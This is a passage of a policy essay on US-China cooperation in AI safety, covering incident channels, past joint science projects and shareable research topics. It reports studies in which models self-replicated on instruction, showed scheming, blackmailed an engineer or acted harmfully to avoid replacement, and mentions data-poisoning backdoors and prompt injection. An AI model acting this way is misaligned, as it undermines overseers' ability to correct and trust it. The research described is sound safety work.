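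Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the channel is an easily achievable way to build confidence, but he doubted that the two countries would use it effectively. Older lines of communication have not always worked. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

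Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful. He argues that the two sides can set up the channel without trusting each other first, as long as they accept that both are vulnerable. He wants them to name contacts, classify incidents and agree on emergency procedures, so that they can establish the facts before either side misjudges the other's intentions. Trust would still matter once an alert arrived, because the recipient would have to decide whether to believe it. An alert, like a satellite collision warning, is easier to believe if the recipient can check part of it, for example by looking for the attacker's traces in its own computer logs.

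### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described a wider agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the two countries "expect to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models" before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A summary of the speech in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) stated this expectation as fact, saying the dialogue "will share testing methods". EconoTimes found that China's public summary of the September agreement does not mention testing.

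An exchange of this kind would be the closest the two governments have come to technical work on AI safety, though it could still be quite modest. American officials might explain how they check whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and Chinese officials might describe their own procedure, without either side running a test or giving the other access to a model.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious the same day, saying there had been conversations "at a technical level" but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

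Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xinhua's account mentions neither model testing nor a round of the AI dialogue.

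AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent gave a fuller version on television the next day. He said the leaders agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. But he also spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions", which is a much stricter rule, and Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control. The governments have not published a shared text, so the claim rests on an American minister's account of the conversation.

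BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on basic safety rules, but the Chinese account does not confirm it. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he also opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI but is also willing to talk to the United States directly, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Both countries can therefore accept direct talks more easily than a global treaty.

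The promised November round does not seem to have taken place as a separate meeting. The governments had not announced a date by 17 November, and a week later a photo caption in the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the dialogue as due that month. The caption accompanies Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), which argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Officials may have met privately, as Rubio's remark suggests, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the promised exchange.

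Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The wider dispute will probably be no easier to resolve by then. Three days before the two leaders met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders' warmth had not settled the arguments over chips and export controls.

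### What researchers have agreed on

Scientists from China and the West agreed more easily than their governments did. In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, senior researchers from both sides met at an English country house for the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial (Track II) meetings. Participants in the series have included Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. Later meetings took place in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025.

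In Beijing they proposed five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help
- taking actions to increase its own power unduly
- helping to develop weapons of mass destruction
- carrying out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently causing its developers to misjudge its abilities or its likelihood of crossing the other lines.

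These lines are more precise than anything the governments have published, and officials could use them as a first draft of the alert thresholds. But they still need numbers. To decide whether the Hugging Face hack crossed the fourth line, someone would have to estimate the damage and decide how much counts as serious.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, summarises published research for policymakers and includes no new experiments. Bengio chairs it, and China was among about 30 countries that nominated experts to advise on the first full edition, published in January 2025. The report helps because Chinese and Western officials can start from the same summary of the evidence.

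In April 2025, more than 100 researchers and officials met in Singapore, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Singapore Consensus, published in May, lists the research priorities they agreed on for assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. The participants did not set up a laboratory or a budget for joint research.

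All three produced documents. Pregnancy studies and neutrino experiments also began with conversations about what was worth measuring, so it would be unfair to dismiss the AI contacts for that. The AI researchers have been meeting for three years, while Luk and his Chinese colleagues took about eight to get from a first approach to a working detector at Daya Bay. The AI contacts are still young by comparison, but testing a finished model doesn't require digging tunnels and should take much less time to arrange.

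### Chinese safety institutions

A Western government seeking a Chinese partner for such a test would have several to choose from. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, advises Chinese developers and reports on Chinese safety research for readers abroad. It has no frontier model to promote. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the Chinese government supports, has far more engineers and computers, but it develops its own models and so has an interest in how they compare with others. In July 2025 the two organisations jointly published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models.

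The China AI Safety and Development Association appeared in February 2025, around the time of the Paris summit. Chinese experts present it as their counterpart to the American and British institutes that test models. It is a network whose members include the Shanghai laboratory, Tsinghua University and Peking University. Singer, Elmgren and Guest concluded in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025) that the association mainly represented China in discussions abroad and did not yet test models on a large scale itself.

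The association could therefore introduce a foreign team to the right Chinese laboratory, but the laboratory would have to do the work. The American institute, unlike its Chinese counterpart, is part of a government department. The renewed science agreement covers only work between governments, so a Chinese ministry would probably have to sign on the laboratory's behalf.

### The Shanghai tests of 18 models

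The Shanghai AI Laboratory applied its framework to 18 Chinese and Western models and published the results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The researchers examined seven kinds of risk. For each, they considered where someone might use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make that harm possible. They then tested the models for those abilities.

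They compared the results with two thresholds, a yellow line and a red line. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a more limited release. One that crosses the red line should not be released, and its developer may have to stop working on it. A model below both lines is in the green zone, where the developer can release it as usual and keep monitoring it.

No model crossed a red line. The main results for six of the seven risks were:

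| Risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| AI research beyond human control | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The researchers could not rule out that most were yellow |

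The seventh risk was collusion, in which several AI systems work together towards a harmful end.

The finding on biology resembles one that Anthropic, an American company, had reached separately. In May 2025 it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Neither organisation had shown that a model could do this, but both thought the doubt justified caution. If teams in rival countries independently arrive at the same rule, they have a good basis for comparing their tests.

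The result on cyberattacks is out of date. A year after the laboratory put every model in the green zone, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The tests may still have been right in 2025, since models improved a great deal in between.

The results on self-replication depend on the test. In December 2024 Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University published *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, software for operating a computer and told them to copy themselves. Meta's model succeeded in half the trials and Alibaba's in nine out of ten. Yet the Shanghai laboratory later placed most models in the green zone for self-replication.

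Both teams could be right, because a model that can copy its own files on a computer set up for the test may be unable to do so on one with ordinary defences, and may never try unless instructed. The two Chinese teams are a short train ride apart, so politics cannot explain the difference. An American and a Chinese team would disagree just as easily unless they first settled on the instructions, the tools and what counts as a copy.

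### Tests by one side and by both

The Shanghai laboratory could test American models without American help because versions were available to the public. American officials have tested Chinese models in the same way. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which it had downloaded and run on its own computers. The center found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

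That is useful to anyone who wants to build an agent on a Chinese model. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the evaluation to warn against relying on foreign AI, and Chinese readers had good reason to suspect the testers wanted their own country to win. If a Chinese laboratory had run the same tests from the same instructions and got the same result, DeepSeek would have found the result much harder to ignore. Western institutes have tested models together in this way, but without China.

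Researchers at Chinese and Western universities have run AI safety experiments together. Bucknall and colleagues counted co-authored AI safety papers, which is not a count of joint experiments. Some joint papers are surveys or proposals, but others report experiments. *PromptBench*, a 2023 example, had authors from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon and Duke on the American side, and from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Peking University and Westlake University on the Chinese side.

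The team tested whether small changes in a question make language models fail. They added typos, replaced words with synonyms and inserted irrelevant sentences, producing 4,788 altered prompts for tasks such as translation and mathematics. The models often failed on prompts a person would easily understand, especially when the team had changed individual words.

This was a joint experiment on AI reliability, and it needed no agreement between governments. The subject was also among the least sensitive in the field. The models were already available to researchers, the prompts contained nothing dangerous, and some of the authors shared an employer through Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. No Chinese and Western teams are publicly known to have jointly tested an unreleased frontier model, or to have jointly tested any model with questions about weapons that either government would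 want to keep secret.

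## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Of the ten programmes in the table, only the folic acid study and the Daya Bay neutrino experiment ended because the partners had finished their work. Each set out to answer a single question with a number. Laws, scandals or a loss of political support stopped or restricted most of the others.

| Case | Output | What was shared | How trust was built | What ended or limited it |
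|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories, 1994–1999 | A model storage room for nuclear material | Ways to guard and account for material, but not weapon designs | Old friendships, then supervised visits | The Cox Report and a spying scandal |
| Folic acid study, 1993–1999 | Evidence that a small daily dose prevents birth defects | Study data | Joint evaluation and authorship | The work was finished |
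| CDC staff in Beijing, until 2019 | Training for Chinese outbreak investigators | Early knowledge of outbreaks | Daily work with Chinese colleagues | American staff cuts |
| Wuhan grant, 2014–2020 | Research on bat coronaviruses | Summaries, but not notebooks | Personal contact and yearly reports | Suspicion after the pandemic |
| Daya Bay, 2003–2020 | A precise value for theta-13 | All the data | Written terms and blind analysis | The work was finished, but only one American university joined its successor |
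| Space agencies, since 2011 | Collision warnings and loans of lunar samples | Orbits and a little rock | Very little; each side can track satellites itself | The Wolf Amendment |
| Clean Energy Research Center, 2009–2021 | 15 products and faster test methods | Test data, but rarely existing know-how | Contracts on ownership | Loss of political support |
| British-Chinese climate science, since 2014 | Rainfall forecasts for the Yangtze | Climate data and model errors | A leader from each country for each subject | Still running; aid rules limited its subjects |
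| Huawei centre, from 2010 | Hundreds of faults found | Huawei's source code, in one direction | Inspection and an oversight board | American sanctions and a British ban |
| AI contacts, since 2023 | Joint statements, academic papers and a planned incident channel | Mostly published research | Repeated unofficial meetings | Rivalry over chips and models |

Ten cases are too few for statistical analysis, and they aren't a random sample, since projects that failed after one meeting left little to study. Many of the accounts come from people with a stake in the projects, such as Hecker and the scientists the Newton Fund paid.

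Critics are selective about their cases too. Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), by Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, argues that cooperation with the Chinese Communist Party has "consistently" failed. Its best example is Westinghouse, an American company that began building reactors with China under a 2006 agreement. Organisations tied to the Chinese government stole Westinghouse's designs, and by 2020 China had its own state-owned competitor. The loss was serious, but it came from a commercial deal to transfer technology. The paper also doesn't mention any joint project that worked.

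Nobody can test whether Chinese plutonium would have been less secure without the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s. Studies of ordinary academic research, which cover thousands of scientists, come closer to showing cause and effect.

### What the China Initiative did to research

Most of these studies concern the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to fight Chinese economic espionage. In three years, prosecutors indicted about 20 academics in the United States but charged only one with stealing secrets, according to a count by *MIT Technology Review* cited in The Wire China. Other charges included grant fraud and failing to disclose Chinese affiliations. Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was arrested in January 2021, and his laboratory closed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges against him a year later.

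NIH ran its own inquiry, which affected more people than the Justice Department's China Initiative. According to CSIS, NIH contacted 87 institutions about 189 scientists between 2018 and 2020, and at least 54 of the scientists reportedly lost their jobs. Some had omitted information from their grant reports. The Justice Department ended the Initiative in February 2022 after a months-long review, Michigan Public (2022) reported. Civil rights groups had said the Initiative created a climate of fear among Asian Americans.

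To estimate the effect on research, economists and political scientists used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = change for scientists with Chinese partners − change for similar scientists with other foreign partners

If citations fell by 12 per cent for scientists with Chinese partners and by 2 per cent for the others, the estimated effect of the political tension would be a loss of 10 percentage points. The method assumes that without the tension, citations would have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

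*The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) followed about 113,000 American life scientists, of whom 35,140 had published with someone in China between 2010 and 2014. After the NIH inquiry began, the scientists with Chinese co-authors published 2.1 per cent fewer papers in their field than the comparison group, and their papers received 10.1 per cent fewer citations. The effect had already appeared in 2019, before the pandemic, though the pandemic might explain part of it.

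American scientists with Chinese partners also lost funding. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, compared 6,926 scientists who had written at least three papers with Chinese colleagues with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. After 2018, those with Chinese partners received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year.

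Some researchers may have stopped applying for federal grants. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities for *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022). Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more, and 65 per cent of all respondents worried about working with China. The sample was not random, and Xie and colleagues warn that the results probably overstate the harm.

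Chinese scientists' work suffered too. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) compared 23,662 Chinese researchers who had relied on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on Europeans. Citations fell by 6 per cent for those with American ties, and they published about 9 per cent fewer papers in leading journals. Another study with a similar design found a much smaller effect.

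*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found no measurable fall in the number of papers by scientists in China who had drawn heavily on American research. This conflicts less with Aghion and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Aghion and colleagues studied people who had lost co-authors, not people who cited American work, and they too found only a small effect on the number of papers.

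Aghion and colleagues estimate that the loss for each affected Chinese researcher was about as large as the loss Jia and colleagues found for Americans. The pressure therefore slowed Chinese science only by doing considerable harm to American science too. But none of these studies measures the secrets it may have protected, so they can't settle whether the benefits outweighed the harm.

The figures for AI are less conclusive because they show only trends. According to Stanford figures in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), the number of AI papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, but grew by only 2.1 per cent in 2021. The same paper links a fall in machine learning's share of international papers after 2020 to fewer joint American-Chinese papers. Britain has mostly followed the United States. *Polarization and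 Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) found that British AI research is integrated with American but not Chinese research.

### Sensitive subjects and harmless ones

The sensitivity of a subject alone did not determine whether cooperation lasted, so the planners of an AI project can't rely on choosing a harmless one. British engineers examined Huawei's source code for a decade, while the US Department of Energy gave up neutrino research with China, even though that research has little military value. The US government also withdrew the American advisers in Beijing, who worked on infectious disease.

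Publication records seem to support this. In *The Securitization of Science*, Caroline Wagner (2026) found that the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell in every field after 2018. It fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in fields close to military uses, such as computer science and engineering, but by 8 to 24 points in psychology, nursing and other health fields. Wagner thinks scientists kept the partnerships most valuable to them and let the others go.

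By Wagner's figures, the number of papers Chinese scientists published with foreign colleagues rose from about 140,000 in 2018 to 230,000 in 2025, but their share fell because purely domestic output grew even faster. That domestic growth may explain the steep fall in the health fields better than any policy does. The figures also combine partners from all countries, so they would not change if a Chinese engineer replaced an American colleague with a German one.

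Computer science is a broad category, and scientists may have kept working in it while avoiding sensitive topics. Wagner compared the titles and abstracts of computer science papers from before and after 2018. The word "jamming" became about half as common in papers with a Chinese author, although its use rose almost fivefold worldwide. "Facial recognition" disappeared from the Chinese sample. But the sample was small and included papers with no foreign author, so the change may have had little to do with international cooperation.

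The funding data give the claim more support. Li and colleagues found that scientists in high-risk fields, a group that included particle physics, lost more funding than others. Changing topics reduced the losses in low-risk fields but not in high-risk ones. However, the researchers defined risk by how many scientists in a field had stopped publishing, so a field could count as high-risk because it had already suffered.

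The material partners exchange seems to matter more than the name of the subject. Advice on sealing plutonium revealed nothing about a bomb, whereas the Wuhan notebooks could have embarrassed everyone involved. It would therefore help the planners of an AI project to consider how honest disclosure of each file they want to share could harm its owner.

### Trust before and after joint work

Some programmes, such as the exchanges between weapons laboratories, grew out of friendships. Others, such as the British climate partnership, started with people who barely knew each other. Huawei and the British government relied on inspection instead of trust. Joint work can begin without much trust if the partners have a contract, a shared task or some way to check each other's results.

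Researchers who already know each other do seem more likely to keep working together when relations between their governments get worse. Aghion and colleagues found that after 2018 the Chinese researchers' chance of publishing with a new or recent American co-author fell by 1.8 percentage points, or about 7 per cent of its earlier level, while their chance of publishing with one they had worked with for more than five years rose by 1.5 points. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 American scientists, several of whom said they were less willing to start new collaborations with China.

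Trust is one possible reason, but old partners may also have had unfinished papers, shared equipment or students who needed to graduate. Even long acquaintance did not get EcoHealth the Wuhan notebooks.

AI researchers have some old ties to build on. Bucknall and colleagues note, for example, that Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing dates from 1998. The ties between government testers are much newer. If the testers wait for trust before working together, they may have to begin during the next serious crisis. Starting now with a small joint test could give them five years of shared experience by then.

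### Politics and design

Perhaps none of this matters much, because politicians can end any project whatever its contract says. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, gave several examples in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* shortly before the September 2026 summit. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks with the United States on military matters, law enforcement and climate change, though the climate negotiators had done nothing to cause this.

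During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on a telephone link that the two countries had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. A better agreement might let a duty officer acknowledge a warning without asking a minister, but it can't ensure that anyone answers.

Kimmel's remaining example failed partly because of its design. In 2015 the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement soon became ineffective. A promise that an inspector could check might have lasted longer, although governments rarely let anyone inspect their hacking operations.

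Politics has a large influence on whether a programme starts and when it stops. Good contracts were not enough to keep the Clean Energy Research Center going or to bring the Department of Energy into JUNO. But the partners' earlier choices affected what they still had when a programme ended. The Daya Bay physicists all kept their data, while NIH never obtained the Wuhan notebooks. Five-year plans also probably helped the energy researchers continue through Donald Trump's first term.

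Fear is harder to plan for, because it can spread before any rules change. Flynn and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019 ethnically Chinese students became 15 per cent less likely to choose an American doctoral programme. The decline started before the China Initiative and included students who were not from China, so hostility was probably part of the reason.

In the survey by Xie and colleagues, 84 per cent of those who meant to avoid federal grants feared legal liability for mistakes on forms. A joint project could reduce that fear by having a lawyer check every disclosure. It could do less for the 66 per cent who worried that Chinese partners would put them under suspicion, a worry that is reasonable again. In June 2026 Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, said the United States was in "an era of China Initiative 2.0", although most investigations had not yet led to charges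 (Samson 2026, *Trump’s crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*).

The White House budget office's proposed ban on federal funding for joint research with China would stop many projects, however well they were designed. It would also give political appointees more power over grants. The office planned to introduce the rule in October 2026, but a bipartisan funding bill delayed it until December, according to the Global Times. Foundations could still pay for a joint AI test, though they might struggle to find American scientists willing to risk their federal grants.

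## Which research topics could be shared

Joint AI safety research could harm one of the partners in four ways, according to Bucknall and colleagues:

- It could advance AI capabilities in general, including dangerous ones.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up or move ahead.
- It could expose secrets about other sensitive matters, such as the weak points of a power grid.
- It could give a partner the opportunity to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

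They rated four areas of research against these risks: verification, evaluations, shared protocols (written procedures, such as rules for reporting incidents), and infrastructure (the computers and software that safety researchers use).

| Area | Advances AI generally | Helps the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
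| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

### Why verification and protocols look easier

Protocols get the best ratings because the partners mostly write down what both already know. Two teams can agree on what counts as an AI incident without giving each other access to their models. One side might still push for rules that favour its own companies. Chinese companies have done this with some telecommunications standards, though Bucknall and colleagues consider such cases exceptional.

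Partners working on verification can decide beforehand what an inspector may see. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let each other fly over their territory with cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect the aircraft first. An AI inspector could similarly use a tool that reports only how much computing power a training run used. To guard against backdoors, the partners could publish the tool's code and pay outsiders who find flaws in it.

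The low rating suits software better than hardware. Engineers may need to know a lot about an AI chip to build a verification device into it, and the US government is unlikely to let them share that knowledge with China. An inspector in a data centre might also see how its owner protects it. Verification can be slow even when the owner helps, as it was for the engineers who spent years matching Huawei's code.

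Bucknall and colleagues also rated only the risks and did not compare the benefits. A protocol may be safe to share partly because it contains little.

### Evaluations of open-weight models

Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations as riskier partly because a joint test may give a rival access to a model and the computers it runs on. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

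The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Later that year, CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, in a simulated attack on a company's network. The trade site TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

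Such a test would be a poor first project with China, even though the model is public. The testers have to know how to attack a network, and they use elicitation techniques, which are methods for getting the best performance out of a model. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", improved results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A technique that worked as well for cyberattacks would also help attackers.

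Partners could avoid this by testing something less sensitive, such as how often a model invents facts. Bucknall and colleagues think global cooperation could be especially useful for tests in several languages, because no single team knows all the languages and cultures well. The partners would still have to choose their questions carefully, because CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese. A question about the dose of a common medicine would cause less trouble than one about Chinese history.

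All four risks seem minimal for a test like this, which makes it safer than some verification research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a successor to the document that researchers agreed on in 2025, lists verification mechanisms, standards for managing risk and certain risk evaluations among the areas where competitors could cooperate. Whether a project can be shared therefore depends more on what it tests, and on which model, than on whether it counts as an evaluation.

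Both countries have good reason to test open-weight models, even though these are somewhat behind the best closed ones. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, and the British institute earlier estimated a gap of four to seven months for open models, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. But a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the British institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

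### Alignment research and capability spillover

Bucknall and colleagues do not rate alignment research as an area of its own. They do mention reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of capability spillover. After people have compared pairs of answers, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score, and the developer adjusts the original model so that its answers get higher scores. A common formula for the prediction is:

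probability that people prefer answer A = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. The formula works the same way whether people prefer safe answers, useful ones or ones that praise a political party. In 2022, people preferred the answers of a small OpenAI model trained with this method to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

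Other safety research can cause spillover less directly. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. Interpretability research has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which help developers who are short of computing power. Many Chinese developers are short of it because of American export controls.

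By the standards of Bucknall and colleagues, a new alignment method for a frontier model would be risky to develop together. It could improve AI generally, and the partner who was behind would probably gain more. To test the method, the leading company might have to reveal how it trains its models. A dishonest partner could also plant examples in shared training data to make a model misbehave whenever its input contains a certain phrase.

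Most of these risks are much smaller if the method is already public and each team trains its own copy of an open-weight model. There is still useful work to do within these limits, because researchers don't know how widely the published results apply.

### Repeating published experiments

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed results on this question. Its researchers had found that AI models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional situations. For example, some blackmailed an engineer who was about to shut them down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of preventing this in Claude Sonnet 4. It measures training data in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

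| Training data | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of similar situations in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| About as much data, with better explanations of the model's values | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the improved data | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The last result is the most interesting because what the model learned carried over to a different kind of situation, with about a twenty-eighth of the data. In the advice data, a person has the dilemma and the model only talks to them, whereas in the test the model itself has to act. The model trained on advice also did best in a broader check of its behaviour.

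Training on situations like the test was less reliable because it reduced misconduct on the test but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained partly in this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Anthropic's attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some training carries over and some does not, but nobody can yet reliably predict which will. Both accounts also come from one company and concern its own models, which outsiders can't download and retrain.

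Some evidence already comes from Chinese models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) worked with Anthropic to train two open-weight models from Alibaba, first on documents that discuss how an AI should behave and why, and then on ordinary conversations in which an AI follows those principles. In the test, each model handled a company's email, learned that the company might replace it and had a chance to do something harmful to prevent this. The misconduct rate fell from 68 to 5 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54 to 7 per cent in Qwen3-32B. Neither training stage alone produced a comparable reduction.

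An American and a Chinese team could repeat this experiment on Qwen and on an American open-weight model of similar size, such as Meta's Llama. Each team would train both models and share its results with the other. If the method worked on Qwen but not on Llama, they would know it depends on something in the model's earlier training. If the two teams got different results from the same model, one of them had probably made a mistake or left something out of its description. The code is public, and neither team would need to see the other's unpublished work.

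The partners would have to choose carefully which model writes the training documents. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude to write and improve theirs. If a Chinese team did the same and then trained Qwen on the results, it would be training a Chinese model on an American model's output. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this in September 2026. The teams could use an open-weight model instead, if its licence permits this.

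They would also have to agree on what to teach. In a smaller experiment, Li, Wichers and colleagues first trained two copies of a Llama model on different documents. One set explained certain cheese preferences by a belief in affordable goods, and the other explained them by a liking for American culture. Both copies were then trained on the same statements of those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and economics. A government could use the same method to teach a model loyalty to a party, so a rule against blackmailing one's employer would be a better subject for a joint experiment than political values.

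Even if the project succeeded, the partners would need to test other models, because the Qwen models are much less capable than frontier models. They would also need harder tests, because with enough ordinary training Qwen3-32B got close to zero misconduct even without the special documents.

### Topics that officials might accept

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, Kimmel asked 13 experts to rate 12 possible topics for official talks on AI safety. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six worked on AI safety or took part in unofficial dialogues. They rated each topic from 1 to 5 for importance and for the chance that official talks would make real progress on it.

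Both groups thought cooperation on the topics was valuable, but the former officials were more pessimistic about achieving it. They thought it was more likely than not on only two topics. One was nuclear risk, on which Biden and Xi had already agreed a statement. The other was the use of new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software, which companies in both countries use.

When Kimmel combined feasibility and importance, nuclear risk was still near the top. The other leading topics were chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; biosecurity controls on models; and the risk from terrorists and other non-state actors. Bucknall and colleagues warn that tests on such weapons could reveal secrets, which can make these topics unsuitable for a joint laboratory. Officials can still discuss which dangers worry them, and what they have done about them, without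 exchanging test questions.

The poll was small, and Kimmel found the participants through professional contacts and referrals. All the former officials were American, so their answers show how American negotiators judge the prospects. Chinese officials might choose other topics.

Documents from both countries give a broader picture, though an older one. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including laws, standards and company reports. They rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak:

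| Overlap | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strong | Reliability, openness towards users, using AI to improve safety, consulting companies and experts |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias, interpretability, evaluations, watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy, legal liability, disclosure of information |

China and the United States sometimes used similar terms for different concerns. Both countries wanted developers to test models for dangerous knowledge of chemistry. A Chinese benchmark put hazardous chemicals in the same category of forbidden content as gambling and pornography. American documents focused on whether a model would make building a weapon easier than it already was with the internet. A model that refused to name a poison but explained how to buy weapon-making equipment could pass the Chinese test and fail the American one.

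This difference may have narrowed since Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents in April 2024. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a finding that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk tests had become more like American and British ones. On the American side, Biden's executive order on AI, which Siddiqui and colleagues relied on heavily, is no longer in force.

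They recommend that governments discuss tests related to national security and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors. Standards bodies would handle reliability and resistance to attack in commercial products. This division is sensible because engineers can compare how often a translation program fails without waiting for officials to reach an agreement on bioweapons.

Both the poll and the documents suggest that repairing open-source software could be a shared topic. Biden's order called for trials of AI that finds flaws in software, and the Chinese company Tencent has described using AI to detect cyberattacks. Some topics in Kimmel's poll came from Siddiqui and colleagues' work, so the two sources are not fully independent.

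Working together on using AI to find software flaws is riskier than it sounds, because a model that finds a flaw can often help someone exploit it, and a partner could keep the best discoveries for its own spies. In a cautious version of this work, each country would use its own models, report flaws to the software's maintainers, and discuss its methods only after the maintainers had fixed the flaws.

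### The case against cooperation

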